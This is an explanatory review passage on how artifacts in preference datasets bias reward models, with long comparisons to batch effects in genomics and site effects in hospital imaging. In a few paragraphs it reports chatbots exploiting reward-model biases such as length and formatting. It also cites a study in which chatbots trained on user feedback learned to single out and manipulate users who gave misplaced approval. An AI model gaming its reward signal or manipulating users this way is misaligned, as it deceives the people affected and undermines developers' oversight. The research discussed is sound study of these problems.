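If a developer simply combined all five sources, about 96% of the mathematics pairs would come from TuluDPO and ORPO, and more than half of the coding pairs would come from Code-Preference-Pairs. Any peculiarity of those sources would then look like a preference about mathematics or code.

Code-Preference-Pairs has an obvious collection artifact. Its makers used working programs with explanatory comments as the winners and created the losers by inserting unmarked bugs. Djuhera and colleagues found that in some pairs the two programs do the same thing, and the winner just has more comments. A reward model could therefore do well on this dataset by favoring programs with more comments, but Djuhera and colleagues did not check whether reward models do so.

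Prompt quality also varies. The language model rated more than 75% of prompts good or excellent in four of the datasets, but it rated 35% of HelpSteer2 prompts average or worse, often because the user's intent was unclear. When a prompt is unclear, annotators have to guess what a good answer would be.

Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels by scoring both answers in every pair with an existing reward model, FsfairX. In TuluDPO, UltraFeedback, ORPO and HelpSteer2, the rejected answer scored higher in 20 to 30% of pairs. They regard these pairs as misaligned, which is too strong because FsfairX was trained on HH-RLHF, Reddit votes and UltraFeedback, so its scores reflect those sources' preferences. Agreement of 70 to 80% is also about as high as agreement between people, which was 73% among InstructGPT's annotators. The disputed pairs probably include wrong labels, near-ties and real differences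 between the datasets' standards, and the score alone can't distinguish them.

Tracing a disputed pair to its origin would help, but this is often difficult when datasets are mixed. TuluDPO draws on more than seven datasets, including UltraFeedback, and inherits their pairs without information on each pair. A developer who adds UltraFeedback to TuluDPO therefore counts many prompts twice. Treating TuluDPO as a single batch also overlooks the separate batches it contains.

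## What have direct tests caught reward models learning?

An artifact in a dataset does harm only if a reward model learns it, and only a test of the trained model can show that. Verhoeven and colleagues ran such a test on the PRISM dataset and Community Alignment. They measured how much a reward model's judgment of a preference pair depends on having seen that very pair in training, a quantity called counterfactual memorization:

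$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair left out}\big]$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a reward model gives to the user's actual choice, averaged over several training runs. Memorization is $P$ when the pair was in the training data minus $P$ when it was not. Suppose reward models give the user's choice a 95% chance after training on the pair and 90% otherwise. Memorization is then only 0.05, because what they learned from other pairs was nearly enough to predict the choice. If the figures are 95% and 30%, memorization is 0.65, because the other pairs led the models to favor the response the user rejected, and they had to memorize this pair to predict the choice.

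The researchers used 57,900 pairs from the PRISM dataset and 137,000 from Community Alignment, the latter from about 770 people in India and the United States who wrote in English. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on random subsets of the pairs, starting each from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Each pair appeared in 20 of the 25 subsets. They split the data by user, so no reward model trained on any choices by the people it was tested on. A reduced version of the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B gave results that correlated strongly with those from the 1B model.

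Training ran for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one. Accuracy fell from 65% to 63% on the PRISM dataset and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The extra passes make memorization easier to study, but they probably also make it more common than in a reward model a developer would use.

### Which model wrote the answer

To find out what the memorized pairs had in common, Verhoeven and colleagues described each pair by dozens of features, such as length, politeness and refusals, plus the information that came with the dataset. They used a small neural network to predict from these features how well the reward models would do on a pair. They then used Shapley values, a standard attribution method, to divide each prediction among the features. The table shows the average influence of some groups of features in the PRISM dataset.

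| Group of features | Pairs seen in training | Unseen pairs | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models wrote the answers | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| How far apart the user rated the answers | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusals and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Traits of the user | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Which models wrote the answers had the most influence in every column, although the reward models received only text, without model names. The reward models consistently scored some of the 21 models higher than others, in nearly the same order as users did. When a user preferred the answer of a generally less popular model, the reward models did moderately worse if they had trained on the pair and much worse if they hadn't. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models associate a model's style with being preferred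 and memorize the exceptions.

That is a plausible reading, but a reward model that judged only quality would show some of the same pattern. Stronger models usually write better answers, and some of the labels that favour the weaker model will be mistakes, which a reward model can memorize but not predict. The ranking also depends on how one measures importance. On its own, the identity of the models explained 12% of the variation in performance on unseen pairs and only 2% of the variation in memorization.

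Length had more than twice as much influence on unseen pairs as on seen ones. The reward models tended to favour the longer or more complex answer in a new pair, and had to memorize the cases in which a user preferred the shorter one. In the pairs they memorized most strongly, the preferred answer was often brief, sometimes a single word. Wu's finding that scores follow length more closely when labels are noisy is consistent with these results.

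The user's ratings had a large influence partly because the training loss for the PRISM dataset took account of how far apart the user had rated the two answers, so it treated pairs with a large gap differently from the start. Verhoeven and colleagues think the reward models wasted capacity by memorizing easy pairs when they could have memorized difficult ones.

### The second recruitment wave

One model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment, so model identity can't play a role there. User traits had the most influence on unseen pairs (0.50, against 0.38 for how clearly people preferred one answer). Most of that influence came from the drop in performance mentioned earlier for people with at most a secondary education, who supplied 22% of the pairs. Education was nearly always the most influential feature on their pairs.

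The table shows how closely education coincides with the recruitment wave:

| | At most secondary | Some post-secondary | Higher | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 2% | 6% | 79% | 87% |
| Second wave | 13% | 1% | 0% | 13% |

The percentages are shares of all users and don't add up exactly because of rounding. The confounding is almost complete, but about 15 people with at most a secondary education came from the first wave. Comparing them with the roughly 100 from the second wave would be a start, although 15 people are too few for a firm answer.

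Verhoeven and colleagues attribute the drop to recruitment and describe it as memorization of a dataset artifact. There is good evidence that the two groups of pairs differ, but weaker evidence that the reward models learned to recognise the second wave. When the researchers left out some second-wave users, about four fifths of the others were still in the training data. If second-wave users had shared a preference that the reward models could recognise from the text, training on those who remained should have helped the models predict the choices of those left out. Instead, the reward models did worse on them. Second-wave users' choices may have been harder to predict, for instance because they labelled less carefully. Or these users may have had different preferences, but nothing in the text revealed which wave a pair came from, so the reward models applied the majority's preferences to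 everyone.

The estimates are also noisy. Training reward models is expensive, so each pair was left out only five times. Together, the features explained 39% of the variation in memorization in the PRISM dataset and about a third in Community Alignment. Verhoeven and colleagues stress that their results are associations, not causes. Establishing a cause requires changing one feature while keeping everything else the same.

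### Rewriting one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to have more of one feature. In their jargon example, a remark that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". GPT-4o then rewrote the result back into a plain version, so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten and differed as little as possible apart from that feature.

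Four reward models, all trained on the public preference dataset Skywork, scored 100 such pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. They chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but most people liked the lists too, so disagreement there was only about 15%.

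Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data to see whether it could explain this. When only one answer in a pair had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. They think reward models amplify such slight imbalances, since the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

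Some of the apparent amplification follows from the Bradley-Terry model. If lists win 65.5% of the time, the log-odds are 0.64, and a reward model that learns exactly this value adds 0.64 points for a list. When two answers are otherwise equal, it will score the one with the list higher every time, rather than 65.5% of the time. A choice rate of 89.5% therefore does not show that the reward model learned a stronger preference for lists than the data contain.

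Jargon is the more telling case because the reward models favored it even though people disliked it when it was the only difference between answers. It was slightly more common in preferred answers, perhaps because knowledgeable answers contain more of it, and the models had learned to reward something that merely accompanied good answers. The link to the training data is a correlation, because all four models learned from the same pairs and no model was trained without the imbalance for comparison. Further training on pairs in which the answer with more jargon was labeled worse weakened the preference, so labels can at least change it.

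### A few hundred pairs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) make the missing comparison for text formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They first tested existing reward models, including FsfairX, which Djuhera and colleagues used to check labels. For each format, they took 200 answers that contained it and paired each with a copy that had the format removed but the same content. The table compares FsfairX's choices with the 700,000 pairs it was trained on.

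| Format | In preferred answers | In rejected answers | FsfairX chooses the formatted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Openings such as "Sure" | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

The direction matches for all six formats, even for emojis, which appear in fewer than 1% of answers. But Zephyr, a chatbot trained by direct preference optimization on UltraFeedback, has an implicit reward that goes against its training data on bold text, exclamation marks and emojis.

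In a controlled experiment, the researchers then removed every answer with bold text or lists from UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. They repeated the training with a small number of added pairs in which the formatted answer always won. An unbiased reward model should score the formatted version higher about half the time.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chooses bold text | Chooses lists |
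|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

At 0.70%, the additions amount to a few hundred pairs. Everything else stayed the same, so they must have caused the change.

That so few pairs were enough is less surprising because the researchers had removed all other examples of the format. The added pairs made up less than 1% of the data but provided all of the evidence about bold text or lists, and they all pointed the same way. An ordinary dataset would also contain pairs that pointed the other way. The experiment therefore applies most directly to a feature that varies in only one batch. If a developer adds a small batch with such a feature, that batch may determine how the reward model treats the feature everywhere.

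### Is it the data or the base model?

Reward models start out as language models trained on far more text than any preference dataset contains, so a bias could come from that earlier training rather than from the preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, two families of open language models. They had each model score every item in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is.

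The reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. One developer had trained a reward model from each family on the same preference data. The Gemma one gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama one to variants of "Freedom". The underlying language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction tuning.

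Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from one small model of each family, with identical data and settings, and tested them every 1,000 steps. On about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between families was widest at the first test and narrowed until about a third of the way through training. When they trained on different amounts of a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely close the gap. The choice of dataset mattered little. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

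The base model is thus a cause of bias, but it can't explain the formatting results, because Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used the same base model every time and changed only the data. The base model's influence probably persists most where preference pairs contain little evidence, and comparisons of long answers contain little evidence on whether freedom ranks above love. The 57.5% figure for bold text, in a reward model trained without any bold text, may also come from the base model, but with 200 test pairs it is only just outside what chance would produce.

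For other biases the two causes are still mixed up. Verhoeven and colleagues used two sizes of the same Llama model, so their check at larger scale can't show whether Llama already favoured the style of certain models. To separate the causes, a developer would train every combination of several base models and several batches, and measure the same bias in each reward model. For base model $m$ and batch $d$, the result splits into

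$$\text{bias}_{m,d} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_d + \gamma_{m,d}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is what the base model contributes whatever the data, and $\beta_d$ is what the batch contributes whatever the base model. The last term covers combinations, for example if one base model picks up a batch's habits more easily than another. A collection artifact would appear in $\beta_d$ or $\gamma_{m,d}$.

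Tracking a bias during training can also help identify its source. An inherited bias should be strongest early on and fade, as the gap between Llama and Gemma did, while one learned from the pairs should grow. A more direct check would be to reverse the labels on the pairs that differ in the suspected feature. If the bias comes from the data, it should then change direction.

### What later training exploits

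Zhang, Xiong and colleagues describe excessive length as one of the best-documented ways chatbots exploit reward models. Their own experiments traced a bias toward bold text and lists through the reward model to the chatbot.

The researchers used the reward model trained on both kinds of added pairs for best-of-N selection, choosing among up to 256 answers. The share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The reward model trained without the added pairs also raised both shares, but typically by less. The same was true when they used the reward models to label answers for direct preference optimization. Since the reward models differed only in the added pairs, these comparisons are good evidence that a small artifact in the data can affect a chatbot's answers.

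They also compared training methods, starting from a chatbot that rarely used bold text. In the offline method, the chatbot writes all its answers before training begins, then trains on the reward model's scores for them. In the iterative method, it writes new answers after each round of training. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Chatbot | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
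|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline preference optimization | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative preference optimization | 26.9% | 55.6% |

Training methods that keep generating new answers increased the use of the format far more. A chatbot that happens to use bold text gets a higher score, uses it more often in the next round, and is rewarded again. But it's unclear how much of the increase came from the added pairs. Another group had trained the same starting chatbot with a similar iterative method and a reward model whose data had no deliberately added pairs, and that chatbot used bold text in 41.5% of its answers. Ordinary preference data can evidently produce a format bias at least as strong as the one seen with the added pairs.

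Later training can also exploit the source of the answers. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs in which GPT-4o always wrote the preferred answer and the chatbot being trained wrote the rejected one. With direct preference optimization, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and even a linear classifier could tell the two kinds of answer apart. This is close to the case of Pukdee and colleagues, in which a reward model learns to detect authorship.

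The resulting chatbots did about as well as others on general benchmarks, but much worse in safety tests than chatbots trained only on pairs of their own answers. The labelling also differed, because a reward model had picked the safer of the chatbot's own answers, while GPT-4o's answers were automatically treated as better. However, chatbots trained on answers from several models, with a reward model picking the winner and loser, also did worse than those trained on their own answers. Wang and colleagues therefore reasonably blame the mixing of sources, at least for synthetic pairs and training without a separate reward model.

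No comparable evidence shows chatbots exploiting what a reward model has learned about annotator pools or collection dates. The closest evidence comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), in which chatbots trained on user feedback learned to single out users who gave misplaced approval, even when only 2% of users did so. Those chatbots could infer the type of user from the conversation. A chatbot trained on pooled preference data would need a similar clue, such as a type of prompt that only one annotator pool wrote, to learn to please that pool specifically. Without such a clue, the pool's habits could still shift the chatbot's answers to everyone.

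## What did genomics learn about batch effects?

A gene-expression table has a row for each gene and a column for each sample, such as a piece of tissue or a patient's blood. Each number records how active one gene was in one sample.

A new reagent or a warmer laboratory can shift the measurements of thousands of genes at once, so two groups of samples can seem to differ for reasons unrelated to biology. Such a shift is much easier to notice than an error in one measurement because thousands of genes share it. But laboratories rarely record the actual cause, so analysts usually have to use a proxy such as the processing date.

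### Ancestry and processing year

In 2007, Spielman and colleagues reported that about a quarter of 4,197 genes differed in average activity between people of European ancestry and people of Chinese or Japanese ancestry. They counted only genes with a p-value below 0.00001, where the p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the groups were really the same. Akey, Biswas and colleagues (2007), in *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations*, reanalysed the data with a method that uses all the p-values and estimated that at least 78% of the genes differed. Genes that don't differ have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of them lie above 0.5. If 11% of all genes have a p-value above 0.5, about 22% don't differ and the other 78% do.

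They found this implausible, because they had recently estimated 17% for people of European and African ancestry. That study had only eight people per group, so they drew groups of eight from Spielman's data 1,000 times and still got an average of 43%.

Dates in the raw files showed that the laboratory had processed nearly all the European samples in 2003 and 2004, and all the Asian samples in 2005 and 2006.

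| Comparison | Genes estimated to differ |
|---|---|
| European and Asian samples | 78% |
| Processing years, all samples | 94% |
| Processing years, European samples only | 79% |
| European and Asian samples, corrected for year | 0% |

The third row is the best evidence of a batch effect, because ancestry stays the same and only the year changes. Ancestry and year coincided almost completely, so correcting for one also removed the effect of the other. The zero in the last row therefore doesn't mean that the populations are alike. Akey and colleagues say that some of the reported differences may be real, but that these data can't show which.

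According to Spielman's paper, the processing was randomised by population. In a published reply, Spielman and Cheung conceded that this "was not actually done", but they defended their conclusions. They wrote that another group's study had confirmed their findings and that, for the genes with the best evidence, known genetic variants largely explained the differences. The independent study is the better argument, because a variant that is more common in one population is also more common in that population's batch, so its link to gene activity could also come from the batch.

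### Five batches of mouse and human tissue

The Mouse ENCODE Consortium, a large project on the mouse genome, compared 13 tissues from mice and humans. Its data suggested that a mouse's liver resembles the mouse's other organs more than it resembles a human liver. The result was surprising because earlier studies had mostly found that samples group by tissue, and it raised doubts about the mouse as a model for human disease.

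Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, used codes in the data files to work out which machine and run had produced each sample's data. The 26 samples came from five batches, and only one batch contained both species. When they corrected for batch with ComBat, the samples grouped mainly by tissue. They also changed several other steps of the analysis, but only the batch correction made a large difference.

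The correction did not necessarily reveal the true pattern, because it also removed most of the difference between species, as Gilad and Mizrahi-Man acknowledge. They also acknowledge that they found grouping by tissue more intuitive from the start, and they call the consortium's conclusions "unwarranted, not wrong". The case for grouping by tissue rests on the earlier studies.

### Why nothing can undo complete confounding

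Suppose a gene's activity $y$ depends on a sample's group and batch:

$$y = \alpha + \beta x + \gamma z + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is 1 for group B and 0 for group A, $z$ is 1 for the second batch and 0 for the first, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The aim is to estimate $\beta$, the difference between the groups. If a laboratory runs two samples from group A in the first batch and two from group B in the second, the design matrix, which lists the values that multiply $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for each sample, is

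$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last two columns are identical, so the matrix has rank 2, but there are three unknowns. The equation reduces to $y = \alpha + (\beta+\gamma)x + \varepsilon$, and the data determine only the sum $\beta+\gamma$. If the sum is 5, a group difference of 5 with no batch effect fits exactly as well as a batch effect of 5 with no group difference. More samples of the same kind don't help, because they only repeat the same rows. An analyst can still estimate $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately by assuming something about the batch effect, but the split between them then comes from that assumption rather than from the data.

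Partial confounding is less hopeless but can be nearly as bad in practice. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, give a formula for how much information remains. If batch $i$ contains $n_{iA}$ samples from group A and $n_{iB}$ from group B, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\nu}, \qquad \nu = \sum_i \frac{1}{1/n_{iA} + 1/n_{iB}}$$

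where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\nu$ is the effective sample size. A batch that lacks one of the groups adds nothing to $\nu$. Each row of this table describes 200 samples in two batches, with $\sigma = 1$.

| Batch 1 (A and B) | Batch 2 (A and B) | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 | 0.14 |
| 90 and 10 | 10 and 90 | 18 | 0.24 |
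| 99 and 1 | 1 and 99 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 100 and 0 | 0 and 100 | 0 | No estimate |

In the third row, the result depends almost entirely on two samples, one in each batch. The mouse and human data have the same weakness, since only the one mixed batch can be used to separate the effect of species from the effect of batch.

### Looking for a batch effect

Analysts usually check for batch effects first by plotting the samples on their first two principal components, the directions in which the samples differ most, and colouring each sample by batch. If the colours form separate clusters, the batches probably differ, although if batch and group are confounded, the clusters could also reflect the groups. The first two components may miss a difference. In the corrected mouse and human data, the species differed only on the sixth component, which accounted for 6% of the variation.

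In variance partition, analysts fit a model for each gene with batch, group and other known factors, then calculate how much of the variation each factor accounts for. In a set of human brain samples, *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data* (2011) attributes nearly 50% of the variation to batch, with 42% from the site and 7.3% from the date. When batch and group overlap, the model can't assign the variation they share to either one.

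Another test, kBET (short for k-nearest neighbour batch effect test), is for data on individual cells. It takes a random cell, finds the cells most similar to it, and compares the mix of batches among them with the mix in the whole dataset. Suppose two batches are equally large and a cell has 50 neighbours. A split of 30 to 20 could easily be chance, with a chi-squared statistic of 2.0, but a split of 40 to 10 gives 18, far above the usual cutoff of 3.84. The result is the share of tested cells whose statistic exceeds the cutoff. A high share may reflect a real difference between the batches, such as one containing more of some cell type, rather than a batch effect. A correction that erased the biology would also mix the batches, so a low share after a correction doesn't prove that it worked.

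### ComBat

Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published ComBat in 2007, and it became one of the most common corrections. Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies*, give its model for gene $g$ in sample $j$ of batch $i$:

$$Y_{ijg} = \alpha_g + X_{ij}\beta_g + \gamma_{ig} + \delta_{ig}\,\varepsilon_{ijg}$$

The gene's overall average is $\alpha_g$. The term $X_{ij}\beta_g$ covers known properties of the sample, such as whether the patient is ill. The batch shifts the gene's average by $\gamma_{ig}$ and scales its spread by a factor $\delta_{ig}$.

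ComBat first puts all genes on a common scale by subtracting $\alpha_g$ and $X_{ij}\beta_g$ from each measurement and dividing by the gene's typical spread $\sigma_g$. It then averages the results $Z_{ijg}$ for each gene within a batch to get a first estimate of the shift, $\hat\gamma_{ig}$. With only a few samples per batch, this estimate could be far off by chance.

Empirical Bayes reduces the problem by using the other genes. If a batch raised most genes by about half a unit, an apparent rise of two units in one gene is probably partly luck. ComBat therefore takes the average shift $\bar\gamma_i$ and its variance $\tau_i^2$ across all genes in the batch, and moves each gene's estimate towards that average:

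$$\gamma^*_{ig} = \frac{n_i\tau_i^2\,\hat\gamma_{ig} + \delta^{*2}_{ig}\,\bar\gamma_i}{n_i\tau_i^2 + \delta^{*2}_{ig}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of samples in the batch, and $\delta^*_{ig}$ is an estimate of the spread that also uses data from the other genes. *AutoComBat* points out that the method therefore assumes a batch affects different measurements in similar ways.

For an invented example, take a gene with an overall average of 8.0 and a typical spread of 0.5. In a batch of eight samples from similar patients it averages 9.0, which is 2.0 on the common scale. Across all genes, this batch's shifts average 0.5 with a variance of 0.16, and $\delta^*$ is 0.8. The corrected estimate of the shift is

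$$\gamma^* = \frac{8 \times 0.16 \times 2.0 + 0.64 \times 0.5}{8 \times 0.16 + 0.64} = 1.5$$

With two samples it would have been 1.0, and with 80 samples 1.93, because more data on the gene itself leave less reason to rely on the others. The last step removes the batch's shift and spread and returns to the original scale. *ComBat‐Predict Enhances Generalizability of Neuroimaging Models to New Sites* writes it as follows for brain scans from several hospitals:

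$$Y^{*}_{ijg} = \frac{\sigma_g}{\delta^*_{ig}}\big(Z_{ijg} - \gamma^*_{ig}\big) + \alpha_g + X_{ij}\beta_g$$

A sample measured at 9.4 has $Z = 2.8$, and ComBat adjusts it to $\frac{0.5}{0.8}(2.8 - 1.5) + 8.0 = 8.81$. The batch's average falls from 9.0 to 8.31, not all the way to 8.0, because ComBat treats part of the shift as chance.

In the original version, adding a new batch changes the corrected values of all the old ones, which is awkward for a medical test already tuned to the old values. Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues therefore added a version that leaves one chosen batch unchanged and adjusts the others to match it. They also added a version that corrects only the averages, for cases where the batches should differ in spread, as when a study combines laboratory-grown cells with patient samples.

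### Batches that nobody recorded

ComBat requires a batch label for every sample, whereas surrogate variable analysis (SVA) tries to infer unrecorded batch effects from the data. An analyst specifies the variable of interest, such as illness, and SVA removes its estimated effect from every gene's measurements. SVA then looks for patterns that many genes share in the remaining variation and adds them to the model as extra variables. An unrecorded change of technician could show up this way because it would affect many genes in the same samples.

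Surrogate variable analysis (SVA) treats every shared pattern that the analyst didn't specify as unwanted, but an unknown subtype of the disease could also produce such a pattern. *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore advises against SVA for studies that look for new subtypes.

RUV, short for "remove unwanted variation", avoids some of this guesswork by using negative controls. These are genes that researchers already know to be unaffected by whatever they are studying, so any pattern the controls share must have another source. In matrix form,

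$$Y = X\beta + WA + \varepsilon$$

where $X$ holds the variable of interest, $W$ the unwanted factors in each sample, and $A$ the effect of those factors on each gene. For the control genes $\beta$ is zero, which leaves $Y_c = WA_c + \varepsilon_c$, and the analyst can estimate $W$ from them. The estimate is only as good as the controls. If the illness does affect them, RUV removes part of its effect from every other gene too.

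Negative controls alone don't solve complete confounding. They can show how much the control genes differ between the first and second batches, but the batch may affect other genes by different amounts.

### A reference sample in every batch

The Quartet project measures that amount directly. It grew large stocks of cells from a Chinese couple and their identical twin daughters so that any laboratory can run the same material alongside its own samples. For each gene, the analyst divides a sample's measurement by the reference's measurement in the same batch. If a sample measures 60 and the reference 20, the ratio is 3. In a batch where the instrument reads twice as high, they measure 120 and 40, and the ratio is still 3.

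This works even under complete confounding because the reference adds rows to the design matrix. The same material appears in both batches, so any difference between its two measurements must come from the batch. The counterpart in preference data would be a pair that annotators label in every batch.

Yu and colleagues tested the ratio method against six others on gene activity, protein and small-molecule data, with 15 batches of each. They used one twin as the reference and compared the other three relatives. In the balanced design, every batch contained one sample from each of these three. In the confounded design, each batch contained only one person's samples, with five batches per person.

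Most methods did well in the balanced design. One test scored how well software sorted the samples by person, with 1 for a perfect result and about 0 for chance. After either ComBat or subtracting each batch's average, the score was 1 in the balanced design and around 0 in the confounded one. The ratio method did well in both designs and was the best overall.

SVA and a version of RUV that uses the reference samples also often did well in the confounded design. This is consistent with the algebra because each person had five batches, from different laboratories and with different protocols. Some causes of batch effects therefore varied among one person's samples, and a method could learn them from that variation. With one batch per person, SVA would have had no such variation to use.

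The ratio method probably works somewhat less well than these results suggest. All the samples came from the same type of cell, grown from one family, so the reference closely resembled the samples it was used to correct. With other tissues, a batch may affect the reference and the samples differently. The method also fails for genes that are inactive in the reference, such as male-specific genes when the reference comes from a woman. Yu and colleagues acknowledge both limits and mention an earlier simulation in which the ratio method also got worse under strong confounding.

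The method adds little to the cost, about 3.2% for three reference samples in a run of 96. But labs have to include the samples from the start, so the method can't correct existing data collected without them.

### False confidence after a correction

Many analysts correct the data for batch effects and then analyse it as if it had come from a single batch. Nygaard and colleagues show why this can mislead even when the correction is right on average. The correction subtracts an estimate of the batch effect, and the error in that estimate shifts all the samples in a batch together. If group A is mostly in one batch and group B mostly in the other, the error becomes a difference between the groups, and the later test doesn't account for it.

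They simulated two batches in which the groups were split 1 to 5 and 5 to 1. With 12 samples, the formula above gives an effective size of 1.67, while an analyst who ignores the batches would assume 3. The variance is therefore 1.8 times what the analyst assumes. The factor is the same with 1,200 samples, so collecting more data doesn't help. At that size, a test meant to falsely flag 5% of unaffected genes would flag about 14%. ComBat's pooling can reduce the problem slightly but doesn't remove it.

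Nygaard and colleagues also reanalysed a study that compared a multiple sclerosis drug with its generic version. Several batches contained only one of the two. When they applied ComBat and then ran a separate test, 2,011 genes appeared to differ, compared with 11 when they included the batch in the test itself. Both analyses started from the same data, so the handling of batches explains the gap. In their *Letter to the Editor response* (2016), Towfic, Kusko and Zeskind, who had worked on the drug study, attribute the figure of 11 to an approach that also averaged repeated measurements of the same sample. The published study had counted these measurements as separate observations, which Nygaard and colleagues say strongly affects the results regardless of how one handles batches.

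A second reanalysis is less convincing. In a dataset from the original ComBat paper, the number of gene probes that appeared to differ between groups fell from 1,003 to 377 when the test included batch. But the groups were spread fairly evenly over the three batches, and the formula gives an effective size of 6.8 instead of 7.2. That difference is probably too small to explain the whole drop.

The remedy is to estimate the batch and group effects together and test the group difference in the same model. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation and inference* calls this a one-step method. Its margin of error reflects the actual uncertainty, though it can't recover information that the design lost. Nygaard and colleagues mainly advise spreading the groups evenly over the batches in the first place.

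### Artifacts from the correction itself

Newer instruments measure gene activity in single cells, and corrections for these data are often more aggressive. In *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses are often poorly calibrated*, Antonsson and Melsted (2025) tested eight popular methods on real datasets after randomly assigning each cell to one of two made-up batches. Since there was no batch effect between these batches, a good method should have changed almost nothing. They repeated the test 25 times for each dataset.

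In one dataset, 179 of 2,000 genes differed between two kinds of immune cell without correction, or 154 if the statistical model included the fake batch. After correction with MNN or Seurat, more than 800 seemed to differ. Three of the correction methods changed the data so much that, on average, none of a cell's 30 nearest neighbours were the same as before.

ComBat left the grouping of cells into types almost intact but distorted some of the comparisons between genes. In data from the small intestine, the number of genes that seemed to differ rose from about 200 to about 1,900 after correction with ComBat, MNN or Seurat when the model included the batch. Harmony was the only method that did well throughout, and the only one Antonsson and Melsted recommend. It corrects a condensed version of the data, which analysts use to group the cells, and leaves the original measurements unchanged.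 It also makes smaller corrections where the batches are already well mixed, and it did worse when the researchers switched this off.

The test is limited because a method that did nothing would get a perfect score. *Characterizing and mitigating protocol-dependent gene expression bias in 3′ and 5′ single-cell RNA sequencing* covers the opposite case, a real difference between two laboratory protocols. ComBat and two versions of MNN consistently brought matched measurements from the two protocols closer together. A method can therefore remove a real batch effect well and still introduce false differences when there is none, so analysts need to test it on both kinds of data. Testing for false differences requires no new measurements, because analysts can randomly divide existing data into fake batches.

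## What did multi-hospital imaging learn about site effects?

Medical imaging is a closer parallel to reward modeling than the genomics examples are. In those examples, an analyst chose which groups to compare, and a batch effect distorted the comparison. A neural network trained on medical images learns for itself which details predict a diagnosis, and those can include details that only identify the hospital. Reward models learn from preference pairs in the same way.

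### Pneumonia at three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied the network mentioned earlier that picked up on a metal token in X-rays. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

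A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for 99.95% of new images from NIH and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. It didn't need the token to do this. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

They measured diagnosis by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai data reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals together, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. The combined score is higher than either because many of its comparisons pair a Mount Sinai patient with an NIH patient, and knowing each patient's hospital is often enough to rank them correctly. Ranking X-rays by hospital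 without looking at the images gives 0.861.

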